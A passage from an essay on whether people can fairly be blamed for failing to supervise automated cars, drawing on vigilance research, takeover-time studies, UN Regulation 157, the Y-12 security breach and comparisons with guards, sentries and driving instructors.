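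The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 per cent, and only one of the 16 made them all. They did no worse on the third callout of a flight than on the first. A 16-minute watch is short but long enough for most of the decline usually seen in laboratory studies to appear. Casner and Schooler think the pilots' performance held steady because other duties kept interrupting the watch.

Those duties also led to missed callouts. Pilots made 82 per cent of callouts (93 of 113) when they were doing nothing else, but 42 per cent (11 of 26) when they were talking or operating equipment. They do not seem to have put off other tasks when a callout was near, perhaps because most of those tasks came from someone else.

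The pilots reported off-task thoughts at 36 per cent of all probes; the rate was 10 per cent when they were busy and 43 per cent when they were not. Their minds wandered as often at the start of a flight as later on. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots already know how rarely a flight needs their attention, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to learn this during the experiment.

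Whether pilots' off-task thoughts did any harm depended on when they came. During an arrival, assigned altitudes follow one another almost without a pause. Pilots who reported off-task thoughts at the first probe after a callout fell due had made 68 per cent of those callouts, while pilots who reported thinking about the flight had made 91 per cent. During an approach, the crew often has to wait for air traffic control to assign the next altitude. There, pilots who reported off-task thoughts had made 92 per cent of the callouts, and the others had made 70 per cent. Of the 38 off-task thoughts reported on approaches, 32 came when no callout was pending, which suggests that pilots had some control over when their minds wandered.

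The evidence about thoughts is weaker than the evidence about interruptions. The experimenters could not ask what a pilot was thinking at the moment a callout was due without reminding the pilot to make it, so they relied on the next probe, which might be almost two minutes later. The pilot's answer to the probe before the callout did not predict whether the pilot would make it. Even counting both interruptions and wandering thoughts, Casner and Schooler could account for only 23 of the 35 misses.

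One of their results does not fit the premise well. The monitoring pilots' minds wandered at about a third of probes whether the other pilot was using the highest level of automation or flying entirely by hand, so here the automation made no measurable difference. The pilot's role did make a difference. When the automation was flying, both pilots were in effect watching the same machine, yet participants reported off-task thoughts at 21 per cent of probes as the pilot flying and 41 per cent as the pilot monitoring. Being in charge apparently helped keep their minds on the flight. A Level 2 driver might resemble either pilot, since she is in charge of the car but the car does the steering.

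The callouts also differed from rare failures because pilots expected them, had made them for years and faced nine in under an hour. Missing one was not the same as missing an emergency, and the other pilot had been told not to help as a real colleague would. Even so, expert pilots who knew that someone was observing them missed a quarter of these routine callouts. People can evidently monitor badly even when the events they are watching for are not rare.

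### Do rare events set the mind wandering?

Rarity and mind wandering may partly overlap as causes of missed failures. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed results from 60 people who had searched for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on half the screens for one group and a tenth for the other. After one in four screens, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds were elsewhere. Once the researchers accounted for this, the target's rarity added little to their predictions of misses.

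That surprised Dewis and colleagues, who do not conclude that mind-wandering explains the whole low-prevalence effect. Their statistical models often differed only slightly in fit, and two decades of earlier work point to other causes. Mind-wandering can explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare only if rarity makes their minds wander more. It clearly did so on screens with a target, but not on screens without one, which made up nine-tenths of the rare-target condition. Participants could not know beforehand which kind of screen was coming, so some may have judged how attentive they had been by how the search had gone.

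In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), twelve volunteers supervised an autopilot by watching a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot made a marked change to altitude, speed, heading or flaps. The volunteers had to judge whether it had followed the rule that each change must go in the same direction, up or down, as the one before.

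People responded more slowly after longer waits, by about a quarter of a second between the shortest and the longest. They were right about 90 per cent of the time, however long they had waited or been at the task. After a long wait, they moved their eyes less and rested them longer on one spot, which Ficarella and colleagues take as a sign of disengagement from the task. As the session went on, people blinked more often and for longer, which the researchers take as a sign of falling vigilance. A supervisor might therefore have either problem without the other.

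The steady accuracy is less reassuring than it seems because the analysis left out the trials in which people gave no answer, about a tenth of the total. Those misses matter most for a supervisor. The slower responses may also reflect forgetting rather than disengagement, since the volunteers had to remember the direction of the previous change and a longer wait gave them more time to forget it. A 92-second wait is also very short compared with the months a supervisor may wait for a reliable machine to fail.

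It is also unclear how trust and mind wandering are related. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that people who trust a machine shift their attention from it to unrelated thoughts, but that mind wandering could also make people readier to trust. The three causes may well feed each other, but no experiment has yet followed them all in the same supervisors over months with a machine that almost never fails. The premise that misses rise with reliability is plausible and has good support for rare targets in visual search. For supervised machines, researchers have shown that people monitor poorly under several conditions that reliability tends to bring about, which is not quite the same as showing the rise itself.

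### A fault or a reasonable inference?

"Complacency" is a criticism, since it means checking a machine too little. To show that somebody was complacent, we have to say how often she should have checked, as well as show that she missed a failure.

*A SAMPLING MODEL TO ASCERTAIN AUTOMATION-INDUCED COMPLACENCY IN MULTI-TASK ENVIRONMENTS* calculates how people should divide their attention in a flight simulation where automation handles one of several tasks. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with steady, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others, but became more efficient over time. If growing trust had been making them careless, they should have become less efficient.

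Outside the laboratory, a driver has to work out from her own experience how reliable the car is. Suppose she has made 300 trips with the automation on and it has never failed. If it failed on one trip in a hundred, the chance of 300 trips without a failure would be about 5 per cent, so she can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. If it failed on one trip in a thousand, the chance would be 74 per cent, so she can barely tell from her record whether the true rate is one in a thousand or zero. She has good reason to believe that failures are rare, but not to stop watching.

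An opponent of the argument can point out that the maker told her to watch at all times because her own trips could never reveal the danger, and that she trusted her own impression over that instruction. But instructions seem to do little to change the habit. Drivers whom Kosovicheva and colleagues had told about the low-prevalence effect missed rare hazards just as often as the rest. The maker can also learn the true failure rate much more easily than she can. If 100,000 such cars each make one trip a day, a failure on one trip in a thousand means about a hundred failures daily.

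Complacency also covers several kinds of conduct that deserve different judgements. A driver who picks up her phone chooses to do so. She has much less control over how much evidence she needs before she suspects the car, because long experience sets that threshold. Mind-wandering falls somewhere in between. Casner and Schooler's pilots seem to have done much of it when no callout was pending, which suggests some control for which we could hold people responsible. But their minds also wandered on the arrivals, which offered few such moments, and a driver who must watch the road at all times has no safe moments for it.

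## How long it takes to regain control

The argument's third premise is that a failure often leaves the supervisor too little time to regain control, even if she never takes her eyes off the road.

### A hundred metres at 70 mph

Suppose a driver is supervising a Level 2 car at 70 mph, or 31.3 metres a second. A stationary obstacle comes into view 100 metres ahead, and the car does not react to it. If she brakes hard, at 8 m/s², the distance she needs to stop is

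v² ÷ 2a = 31.3² ÷ 16 ≈ 61 metres

That leaves 39 metres, which the car covers in about 1.2 seconds. In that time she has to notice the obstacle, realise that the car will not stop, decide what to do and get her foot on the brake. If she takes longer, the speed at which she hits the obstacle rises steeply.

| Time before braking starts | Distance covered by then | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 38 m | None: the car stops just short |
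| 1.5 s | 47 m | 26 mph |
| 2.0 s | 63 m | 44 mph |
| 2.7 s | 85 m | 61 mph |

Steering would give her about another second. Moving the car 2 metres sideways at 4 m/s² takes one second, so she could start steering as late as 2.2 seconds after the obstacle appears, if the next lane is empty and she can straighten the car afterwards.

Researchers usually measure the time budget up to the moment the car would reach the obstacle, which gives 3.2 seconds here. But harm becomes unavoidable before then, and a driver who brakes has only 1.2 seconds she can use. Published time budgets therefore overstate how long drivers have to act.

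### From noticing to full control

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides a takeover into perception, cognition, decision-making and response. The driver has to notice that something is wrong, look at the right part of the road, understand what is happening, choose a response, carry it out and then steady the car.

What a driver must do to regain control depends on what she was doing beforehand. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses three definitions from Merat and colleagues. A driver is "in the loop" if she is physically controlling the car and monitoring the situation, "on the loop" if she is only monitoring it, and "out of the loop" if she is not monitoring it, even with her hands on the controls. A Level 2 driver who lets the car steer is therefore on the loop at best.

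A driver who has not been monitoring the road or steering can be slower at every step of regaining control. She notices a problem late, and drowsiness makes this worse. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports that people on their normal sleep schedules had slower reactions and more lapses of attention during and after an automated drive than with manual driving. When the driver looks up, she has to find the hazard and work out where the other vehicles are and how fast they are moving, which she would already know if she had been driving. Until she knows whether the next lane is free, she cannot choose sensibly between braking and swerving. She may also have to move her hands from her lap to the wheel and her feet from the floor to the pedals. Because she has not been steering, she has no recent feel for how the car responds and may turn the wheel too far.

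A driver supervising an automated car must also decide whether to intervene or leave the problem to the car, a decision a manual driver never faces.

Drivers can take longer to steady the car than to begin the takeover. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* analysed 540 takeovers in which drivers pressed a button to take control. They took between 1.95 and 5.55 seconds to press it, with a mean of 3.12, and then needed between 0.05 and 21.2 seconds to regain control of the car, with a mean of 3.89. Measuring only the time to the button press would miss more than half of the average takeover. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) similarly calls takeover time "informative but incomplete", because a driver can make a quick first movement and still carry out the manoeuvre badly.

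### When the car asks for help

Most of the published figures concern takeovers that a Level 3 car requests. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. In this research, takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its travel.

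Studies have found no single takeover time that fits every situation. In a 2019 meta-analysis that researchers still quote, Zhang and colleagues found that the studies' mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another analysis, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues caution that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

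People also vary a good deal within a single experiment. In one that the review cites, young drivers with no other task took an average of 3.52 seconds to take over in heavy traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If their times followed a normal curve, about one driver in six would need more than 4.7 seconds. Real takeover times usually have a longer tail on the slow side. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that Eriksson and Stanton recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for takeovers with no urgency. A maker who plans for the average driver therefore leaves many slower drivers without enough time.

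Drivers take somewhat longer to regain control when they have more time, so a long takeover time does not prove that they needed it. In one experiment, lengthening the time budget from 5 to 7 seconds raised the mean takeover time from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds. Drivers also tend to take over better with a longer budget, since under a tight one they respond quickly but often overreact.

Liang and colleagues compared how long drivers took to respond with the time budgets recommended by researchers who had studied how takeovers turned out. Drivers first responded after an average of 2.65 seconds. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds and left an average of 6 seconds after that response. Much longer budgets add little safety, and drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm.

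The driver's readiness only partly explains a poor takeover. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people in a simulator take over when they met either a pedestrian or a crash scene on the road. Participants either had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the other task did, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres. This matters for blame because the hazard, unlike a conversation, is outside the driver's control.

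### When there is no request

All these times start from a signal, so the system has already detected the problem. In a silent failure, the supervisor has to notice the problem herself. There is then no obvious point at which to start timing, and a driver who never responds is left out of the average. Published takeover times therefore overstate how well people handle silent failures.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 drivers in a simulator with a series of silent failures. In one, a pedestrian emerged from behind a parked vehicle and the car neither slowed nor gave a warning. The conditions were fairly easy. Drivers had practised with one such failure beforehand, and the hazard or a clue to it was in view for at least 8 seconds. Three-quarters of the drivers had a windscreen display showing what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both.

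Even so, drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events, or about 15 per cent. They failed more often at night and when something hid the hazard at first. The true result may be worse, because Wang and colleagues counted any firm press of the brake or turn of the wheel before the collision as a success. The simulator paused at that moment, so nobody knows how many of the drivers who responded later would still have crashed. Wang and colleagues also cite the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, as a case in which the driver remained unaware of what the car had failed to handle.

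A takeover warning can come too late to be much help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes track tests in which two cars reached the limits of their steering systems and began to leave their lanes. One car issued a takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both intervals are shorter than the fastest mean in the 2019 meta-analysis.

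### Watching the obstacle and still hitting it

A driver can lose time even while looking at the danger. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) showed this with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation. Each supervised a car as it followed another vehicle around a test track at up to 70 km/h. For most of them, the car drove almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a stationary obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds ahead.

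In the first experiment, 30 drivers were told to supervise and given little further instruction. Eleven looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, and only one driver had started to steer before it did.

Victor and colleagues then tried the obvious remedies on the other 76 drivers, whose car would not brake for the obstacle. Sixteen read a short manual that stressed their duty to supervise. The other 60 learned in training that the car did not detect objects on the road, and watched videos of situations in which the driver must step in. All 76 received reminders when they looked away too much, and 30 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

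The reminders kept people's eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) still hit the obstacle, including nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel. The sixteen who read the manual had an earlier chance to practise intervening. A quarter of an hour before they reached the bag, their car drifted into the next lane, and six of them let it. Five of the sixteen later hit the bag.

Pipkorn and colleagues timed each step in the videos of these 76 drivers. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Most had shown some sign of surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, because they had glimpsed it from a bend before the vehicle in front hid it again. Drivers who reported high trust in the car started to steer a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for those who reported low trust. That 0.8-second difference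 is two-thirds of the time available in the motorway example. All 21 drivers who crashed had reported high trust. About half of them never steered, and a third never touched the wheel.

Their explanations afterwards fit these timings. Most of those who crashed said they had either realised too late that they needed to act or trusted the car to deal with the obstacle. One had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would do it. They lost the time working out what was happening and deciding what to do, which an eye-tracking camera cannot measure. Most of them had been told in training that the car would not detect such an object, but half an hour of excellent driving had made it seem able to handle anything.

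The experiment has weaknesses. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers. They also knew that they were on a test track with staff in the car, and some said that hitting the object would probably have done no harm. Most of the drivers, 55 of 76, did avoid the object. Nobody drove the same course by hand, so we don't know how many manual drivers would have hit it. The experiment still shows that a driver can obey an instruction to watch the road and hold the wheel, yet fail to intervene in time.

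### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives drivers much more time to regain control. It sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which do all the driving at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. While the system is on, the driver may use the car's own screen for other things if national traffic rules permit it.

When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and makes it more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. Until then the system must keep driving. It must also brake or swerve if a collision is imminent.

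At 70 mph a car travels 313 metres in ten seconds. Ten seconds is enough for a first response in nearly all the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed, though not for the slowest people in unhurried takeovers. A driver who does nothing still has some protection, because the car will stop. But after a severe failure the car may begin its stopping manoeuvre at once, without allowing the driver ten seconds, and it may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements.

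The Level 3 driver thus gets a warning and about ten seconds to take over while the car keeps driving itself, whereas the Level 2 driver in the motorway example gets no warning and has 1.2 seconds in a car that is heading for the obstacle. Nearly all the drivers who hit the obstacle on Volvo's track were watching the road. This counts against the usual justification for the difference, which is that a Level 2 driver should already be watching the road and so needs very little time.

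### Would a manual driver do any better?

One could object that manual drivers also take a second or two to react, and that we do not usually excuse them for it. To answer this, researchers have to compare manual and supervising drivers in the same emergency.

In *Drivers are slower to respond to emergencies in semi-automated cars* (2017), Shen and Neyens had 48 people drive in a simulator until a strong gust of wind pushed the car out of its lane. Half drove by hand, and half used a system that steered and controlled the speed. Those using the system responded more slowly and turned the wheel more sharply. But they had also been watching a video, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of automation from that of distraction.

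The parked-van study in McWilliams and Ward's review is a fairer comparison, because the supervisors who reacted more slowly there had no other task.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of expectation. They compared adaptive cruise control, which brakes for the vehicle ahead, with ordinary cruise control, which does not. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, when the vehicle ahead braked and the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control. Neither group had been controlling the speed manually, so the most likely reason is that the adaptive cruise control users were waiting for the car to brake.

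Supervising made people slower in all these studies, but none gives a reliable figure for how much it would slow the driver in the motorway example. With only 1.2 seconds available, a careful manual driver might hit the obstacle too. If so, the opponent would be right that automation had not caused the crash by slowing the driver down. But that would be no reason to blame the supervisor, since we also excuse a manual driver when an obstacle appears too late for anyone to avoid it.

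A manual driver also has more influence over how much time she has to react. She can slow down when she cannot see far ahead, and she does not normally steer towards a barrier without warning. A Level 2 driver can slow down or follow at a longer distance too, but her car may create an emergency that neither choice prevents.

Many takeovers on real roads end well. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 driving, leaving out those in which the driver was simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a junction. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They tracked the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by their closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of those cases, however, it fell lower in the five seconds after that moment than in the five seconds before.

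This does not necessarily mean that the drivers were slow, because the time to collision can keep falling while a driver brakes. It starts to rise only when the driver's deceleration exceeds that of the vehicle ahead by more than c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. For a car closing at 10 metres a second on a vehicle 30 metres ahead, that is 3.3 m/s², and the brakes take a moment to produce it. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of these conflicts were over in about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within five.

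Their data include only takeovers, so they leave out failures that a driver missed altogether. Neither these data nor the experiments, in which researchers choose the time budget, can show what share of failures leave too little time. The third premise therefore holds for some silent failures at high speed, but the evidence does not show that this happens "often."

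## Security guards, lifeguards, sentries and driving instructors: how far the comparisons hold

The guard analogy compares a person supervising a reliable machine to a night guard who finds every door locked for months and may, understandably, stop trying the handles. By this analogy, we should expect the supervisor's attention to slip too, and to do more harm because she has only seconds to act, while the guard usually has minutes.

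This prediction about behaviour does not settle who is to blame. An employer may expect some guards to fall asleep on duty and still dismiss every one he catches.

Carryl Baldwin, a psychologist who studied tired watchers at George Mason University, makes the same prediction about guards in *Pay Attention!*, an ASIS International article for the security trade. She asks how anyone can stay motivated to watch screens when "shift after shift, nothing happens", and says people are likely to miss such rare signals. How well her prediction applies to other watchers depends on five features of the job, for which the table gives rough, typical values.

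| Watcher | How often something happens | Length of watch | Activity | Time to act | Who else is watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrolling guard | Once in months or years | A shift | Walking, checking doors | Usually minutes | Colleagues, alarms, cameras |
| Camera operator | Daily in a town centre, hardly ever at a quiet site | A shift | Switching between screens | Usually minutes | Often colleagues |
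| Lifeguard | Rescues are rare, rule-breaking is constant | Often under an hour | Scanning, warning swimmers | Seconds to a few minutes | Other lifeguards, parents |
| Sentry | Rarely, outside combat | About two hours | Standing or walking | Seconds to minutes | Other sentries, a guard commander |
| Driving instructor | Several times a lesson | An hour or two | Talking, choosing the route | Seconds | The learner |
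| Level 2 driver | Once in hours or months | Up to several hours | Almost none | Often one to three seconds | Usually nobody |

A Level 2 driver may wait as long as a guard for something to go wrong, but then has only a few seconds to act, like a driving instructor. A simulator study by Merat and Jamson, which the human-factors consultant Marc Green describes in *Death By Uber 3*, gives an idea of how much slower such a driver is to respond. When another vehicle appeared from the left, three seconds before it entered their lane, people driving by hand responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4. A guard can respond a second and a half late without anyone noticing, but a driver at motorway speed may not have that much time to spare.

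The driver has a stronger motive to watch than the guard does, because her own life depends on it, whereas a guard who misses a burglar usually goes home unhurt. But motive did not prevent the decline in Mackworth's radar crews.

### People who watch for a living

Researchers have studied working guards much less than they have studied students. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness*, one of the few studies of working guards, compares experienced and novice camera operators and describes research on human performance in this work as scarce.

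*Looking for trouble*, a study of eye movements during live surveillance, describes an older experiment by Tickner and Poulton that used cameras in a prison. People detected 83 per cent of suspicious events when they watched 4 screens, 84 per cent with 9 and 64 per cent with 16. The drop at 16 comes from having too much to watch, which is the opposite of the night guard's problem. The experiment shows that watchers miss things even with 4 screens, but it does not support the idea that they miss them because nothing happens.

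Evidence on lifeguards is more directly about how long people can keep watch. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) reports that lifeguards' detection can start to fall within five minutes of continuous watching. Experience, working memory and the number of bathers all affected the size of the decline, but none eliminated it. The paper also cites a review that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear and air traffic control work.

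Sharpe and colleagues go too far when they say that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. Their statistic, partial eta squared, leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other causes. When the same people are tested repeatedly, it usually also leaves out the stable differences between them. Time could therefore explain much less than 70 per cent of all the variation even when the statistic is 0.70. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that experienced operators can sometimes compensate, which fits the steady performance of the mammogram readers and airline pilots described earlier.

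Baggage screeners have a different problem. They have a steady flow of bags to check, but hardly any contain a weapon, so screeners are prone to missing the rare weapon that does appear. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and making a job more active will not by itself prevent it.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Before dawn on 28 July that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences, painted slogans on the building that holds the bomb-grade uranium and beat on its wall with a hammer. No guard saw them in person until they had cut the third fence.

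The fullest account is the US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). The National Nuclear Security Administration is the agency within the department that runs the weapons plants. The guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off. An officer inside the building checked with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and failed to notice the intruders in the picture. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the viewing glass or gun port. Officers who heard the hammering took it for maintenance, because workers often turned up at night unannounced. Plant officials confirmed the early-morning work but said that the guards' employer took part in approving it. The first officer to drive to the scene told investigators that he did not notice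 the intruders until they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

The Center for Public Integrity's *Audit shows security gaps persist at nuclear weapons complex penetrated by nun* reports investigators' conclusion that the people monitoring the sensors had learned to ignore alarms after persistent false ones, many of them set off by wildlife. Suppose a site has 200 false alarms a day and one real intrusion in ten years, which sets off one alarm. Only about one alarm in 730,000 is then real, and a guard who assumes that the next one is false will almost certainly be right. Each alarm is still worth checking if the building holds bomb-grade uranium, but if each check takes a minute, the guards will spend more than three hours a day on false alarms.

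Y-12 is an imperfect parallel to the Level 2 car because its guards had too many signals, while a driver whose car fails silently has none. The guards also had a definite task, which was to look out of the window whenever an alarm sounded. The officer who silenced the alarm without looking could easily have looked. The officer who looked at the camera picture and saw nobody is closer to the drivers on Volvo's test track, who watched the obstacle and still hit it.

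Managers had done much to put the guards in this position. A fixed camera covering the place where the activists broke in had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 had not classed its cameras as critical equipment, although a sister plant in Texas had. Federal officials and contractors received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out what the faults meant together. Federal officials told the inspector general that they could no longer intervene under a new system of contractor self-assessment. After being told to plan for less money, the security contractor had ended the nightly patrols inside the protected area and cut the number of roving patrols.

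The contractor dismissed one guard, Kirk Garland, who had been the first to reach the activists. He had worked at the department's sites for 30 years and told Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, that he had never been reprimanded. Huotari (2012) reports in *Y-12 security breach 'obvious dereliction of duty'* that a congressman complained at a hearing that September that Garland was, as far as he could tell, the only person fired. The watchdog group POGO called him a scapegoat in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*. Garland lost his last appeal two years later, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Fired Y-12 Guard Loses Final Appeal for Reinstatement* (2014).

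More senior people eventually faced consequences too. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), the deputy energy secretary, Daniel Poneman, said that the department had removed its three top nuclear security officials at headquarters from those duties. It had also reassigned or removed three federal officials at the site and ended the security company's contract. He said those held to account included three senior people at each of the two contractors. Disciplinary proceedings against some individuals were still going on.

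Garland's dismissal is also a poor example of punishment for inattention. By his account, the termination letter cited his failure to take immediate control of the intruders. He replied that they were elderly or unarmed, obeyed his instructions and posed no threat. The dispute was about how he acted after he found them, so it is little help in judging whether an employer may fairly punish a guard for failing to notice someone.

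### Sleeping sentries and patrol clocks

An opponent of the argument can use the guard analogy against it. Employers and armies know that guards grow inattentive, but they demand vigilance anyway. Under Article 95 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, a sentinel who sleeps on post commits a crime even if no enemy comes, and in wartime a court-martial may sentence him to death. The opponent argues that if a tired young sentinel has to stay alert through an uneventful night, a driver can stay alert while supervising an automated car on the way home.

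The sentry's offence is narrow. Article 95 covers sleeping, being drunk and leaving the post, all of which other people can observe. It does not punish a sentry who stays awake but fails to see an intruder. Sentries also usually have some warning that they are getting sleepy, and can move about or call for relief. Prosecutors could charge a sentry who missed an intruder with dereliction of duty if he was negligent, but the Manual for Courts-Martial exempts people who fail through ineptitude. The sentry whom military law punishes is therefore more like a driver who puts on a film than one whose mind wanders for three seconds.

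Defenders of the supervisor also argue that guards' jobs allow for human weakness and hers does not. Guards have patrol clocks, short watches, relief and planted tests, though some of these measures help much more than others.

A patrol clock can reveal that a watchman was absent, but not that he was inattentive. From the nineteenth century, watchmen carried a clock that marked a paper record each time they turned a key kept at a fixed point on their round. In the morning the employer could see whether and when the watchman had reached each point, but not whether he had walked past an open window. A sensor that checks for hands on a steering wheel has the same limitation, as shown by the nine drivers who hit Volvo's obstacle while under instructions to hold the wheel.

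Relief helps with tiredness, but sentries' watches are too long to prevent the vigilance decrement. US Army sentries traditionally stand guard for two hours and rest for four. Mackworth's observers also kept two-hour watches, and most of their decline came within the first hour. European aviation rules are closer to the laboratory findings, normally limiting baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. Such limits are unusual. Sharpe and colleagues find no agreed standards for continuous monitoring that are based on vigilance research.

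Planted tests give watchers more to find. Airport X-ray machines can insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags and then show the screener whether she caught them. Baldwin similarly suggests giving guards occasional false alarms to restore their alertness. These tests differ from the false alarms that did so much damage at Y-12 because a screener who finds a planted gun learns that looking is useful, while a guard who goes out to inspect another deer learns that it isn't.

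A planted test works only if the watcher does not know about it in advance. A month after the break-in, inspectors found a copy of a knowledge test in a guard's patrol vehicle at Y-12, the day before the guards were due to take it. The test and its answers had been passed to many of the security company's employees, including captains and lieutenants, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). The inspector general found no evidence that the company meant to cheat, but doubted the credibility of those who denied any such intent. In 2004 the same office had already confirmed that two guards saw computer simulations of a performance test beforehand. In 2005 it found that guards at Oak Ridge routinely worked more than 60 hours a week, above the limit for safe operations, and signed for training they had not received.

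Employers can therefore design a guard's job around his weaknesses, but they often do it badly and may still punish him. The reply still holds as a point about fairness, because an employer who cancels patrols and leaves cameras broken has less ground for complaint when a guard misses something. It also distinguishes professional supervisors from motorists. Waymo, which develops automated cars, has proposed giving its test drivers frequent breaks, fatigue training, alertness checks and small tasks such as pressing a button, according to Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk* (2022). A motorist in a Level 2 car can stop for a break, but nobody takes over for her, and no carmaker could safely introduce real steering errors to keep her in practice.

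Several watchers are less of a safeguard than they appear. Two people who each miss one failure in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but each may relax because the other is there. Sharpe and colleagues warn of this in teams that work alongside AI monitoring tools, though they say very little research has tested it. At Y-12, several officers had a chance to discover the same intruders, but their misses were hardly independent, because the same false alarms and night-time maintenance had shaped what they all expected.

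### The driving instructor

Driving instructors are the best counterexample to the claim that nobody can supervise a car. An instructor sits beside the learner, who does the steering, and may have only a second or two to prevent a crash. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a 2018 essay, uses the comparison to defend testing automated cars on public roads. Its author remembers swerving as a learner when another car passed very close, and the instructor using the second brake pedal.

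We can't tell from one memory how many errors instructors miss. Still, people have long trusted them with the work, which suggests that a shortage of time alone does not make supervision hopeless. The instructor expects mistakes because learners make them constantly. She can start on quiet roads, talks to the learner throughout, and soon learns which manoeuvres he finds hard. She also doesn't have to wonder whether he has a plan for the parked van ahead, as several of Volvo's drivers wondered about their car.

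An experiment by Fu and colleagues, which Green describes, supports the idea that people stay alert when they expect errors. Participants supervised a simulated car that had to brake for pedestrians. In one set of trials the car sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian, and the supervisors stayed vigilant, responded fast and avoided collisions. In a second set it braked correctly every time until the last trial, when it failed and most of the supervised cars hit the pedestrian. This experiment tests the effect of reliability more directly than the complacency experiments described earlier. But the reliable set came second, so fatigue may have contributed, and it lasted minutes rather than months.

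*Safety Drivers for Robocars* concedes that safety driving is harder than instructing, because it goes on for so long and because drivers relax more easily as the car improves. It compares a reported rate of one intervention every 13 miles at Uber with the rate of one every 80,000 miles that Google's project, now Waymo, once reported. At an average of 30 mph, the Uber driver would have to step in about every 26 minutes, much like an instructor. The Google driver, like the night guard, would wait about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

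The essay suggests there may be a "valley of danger" between these extremes, where a car is good enough to make people complacent but not good enough to go unsupervised. Cruise control comes before this valley, since a driver who has to adjust it every few miles stays alert. The design researcher Don Norman similarly argued in 1990 that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete.

The share of failures a safety driver can miss before a test car becomes more dangerous than an ordinary one depends on how rare they are. Let d be the number of miles between failures that need a human, and m the share of them that the safety driver misses. If every miss caused an accident, there would be one accident every d/m miles. The essay puts ordinary drivers at about one police-reported accident every 500,000 miles, so a test car matches them when

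m = d ÷ 500,000

The safety driver can miss no more than about one failure in 38,000 in the car that needs help every 13 miles. That limit is too strict, because many interventions presumably prevent nothing worse than an awkward stop. The limit is about one in six for the car that needs help every 80,000 miles.

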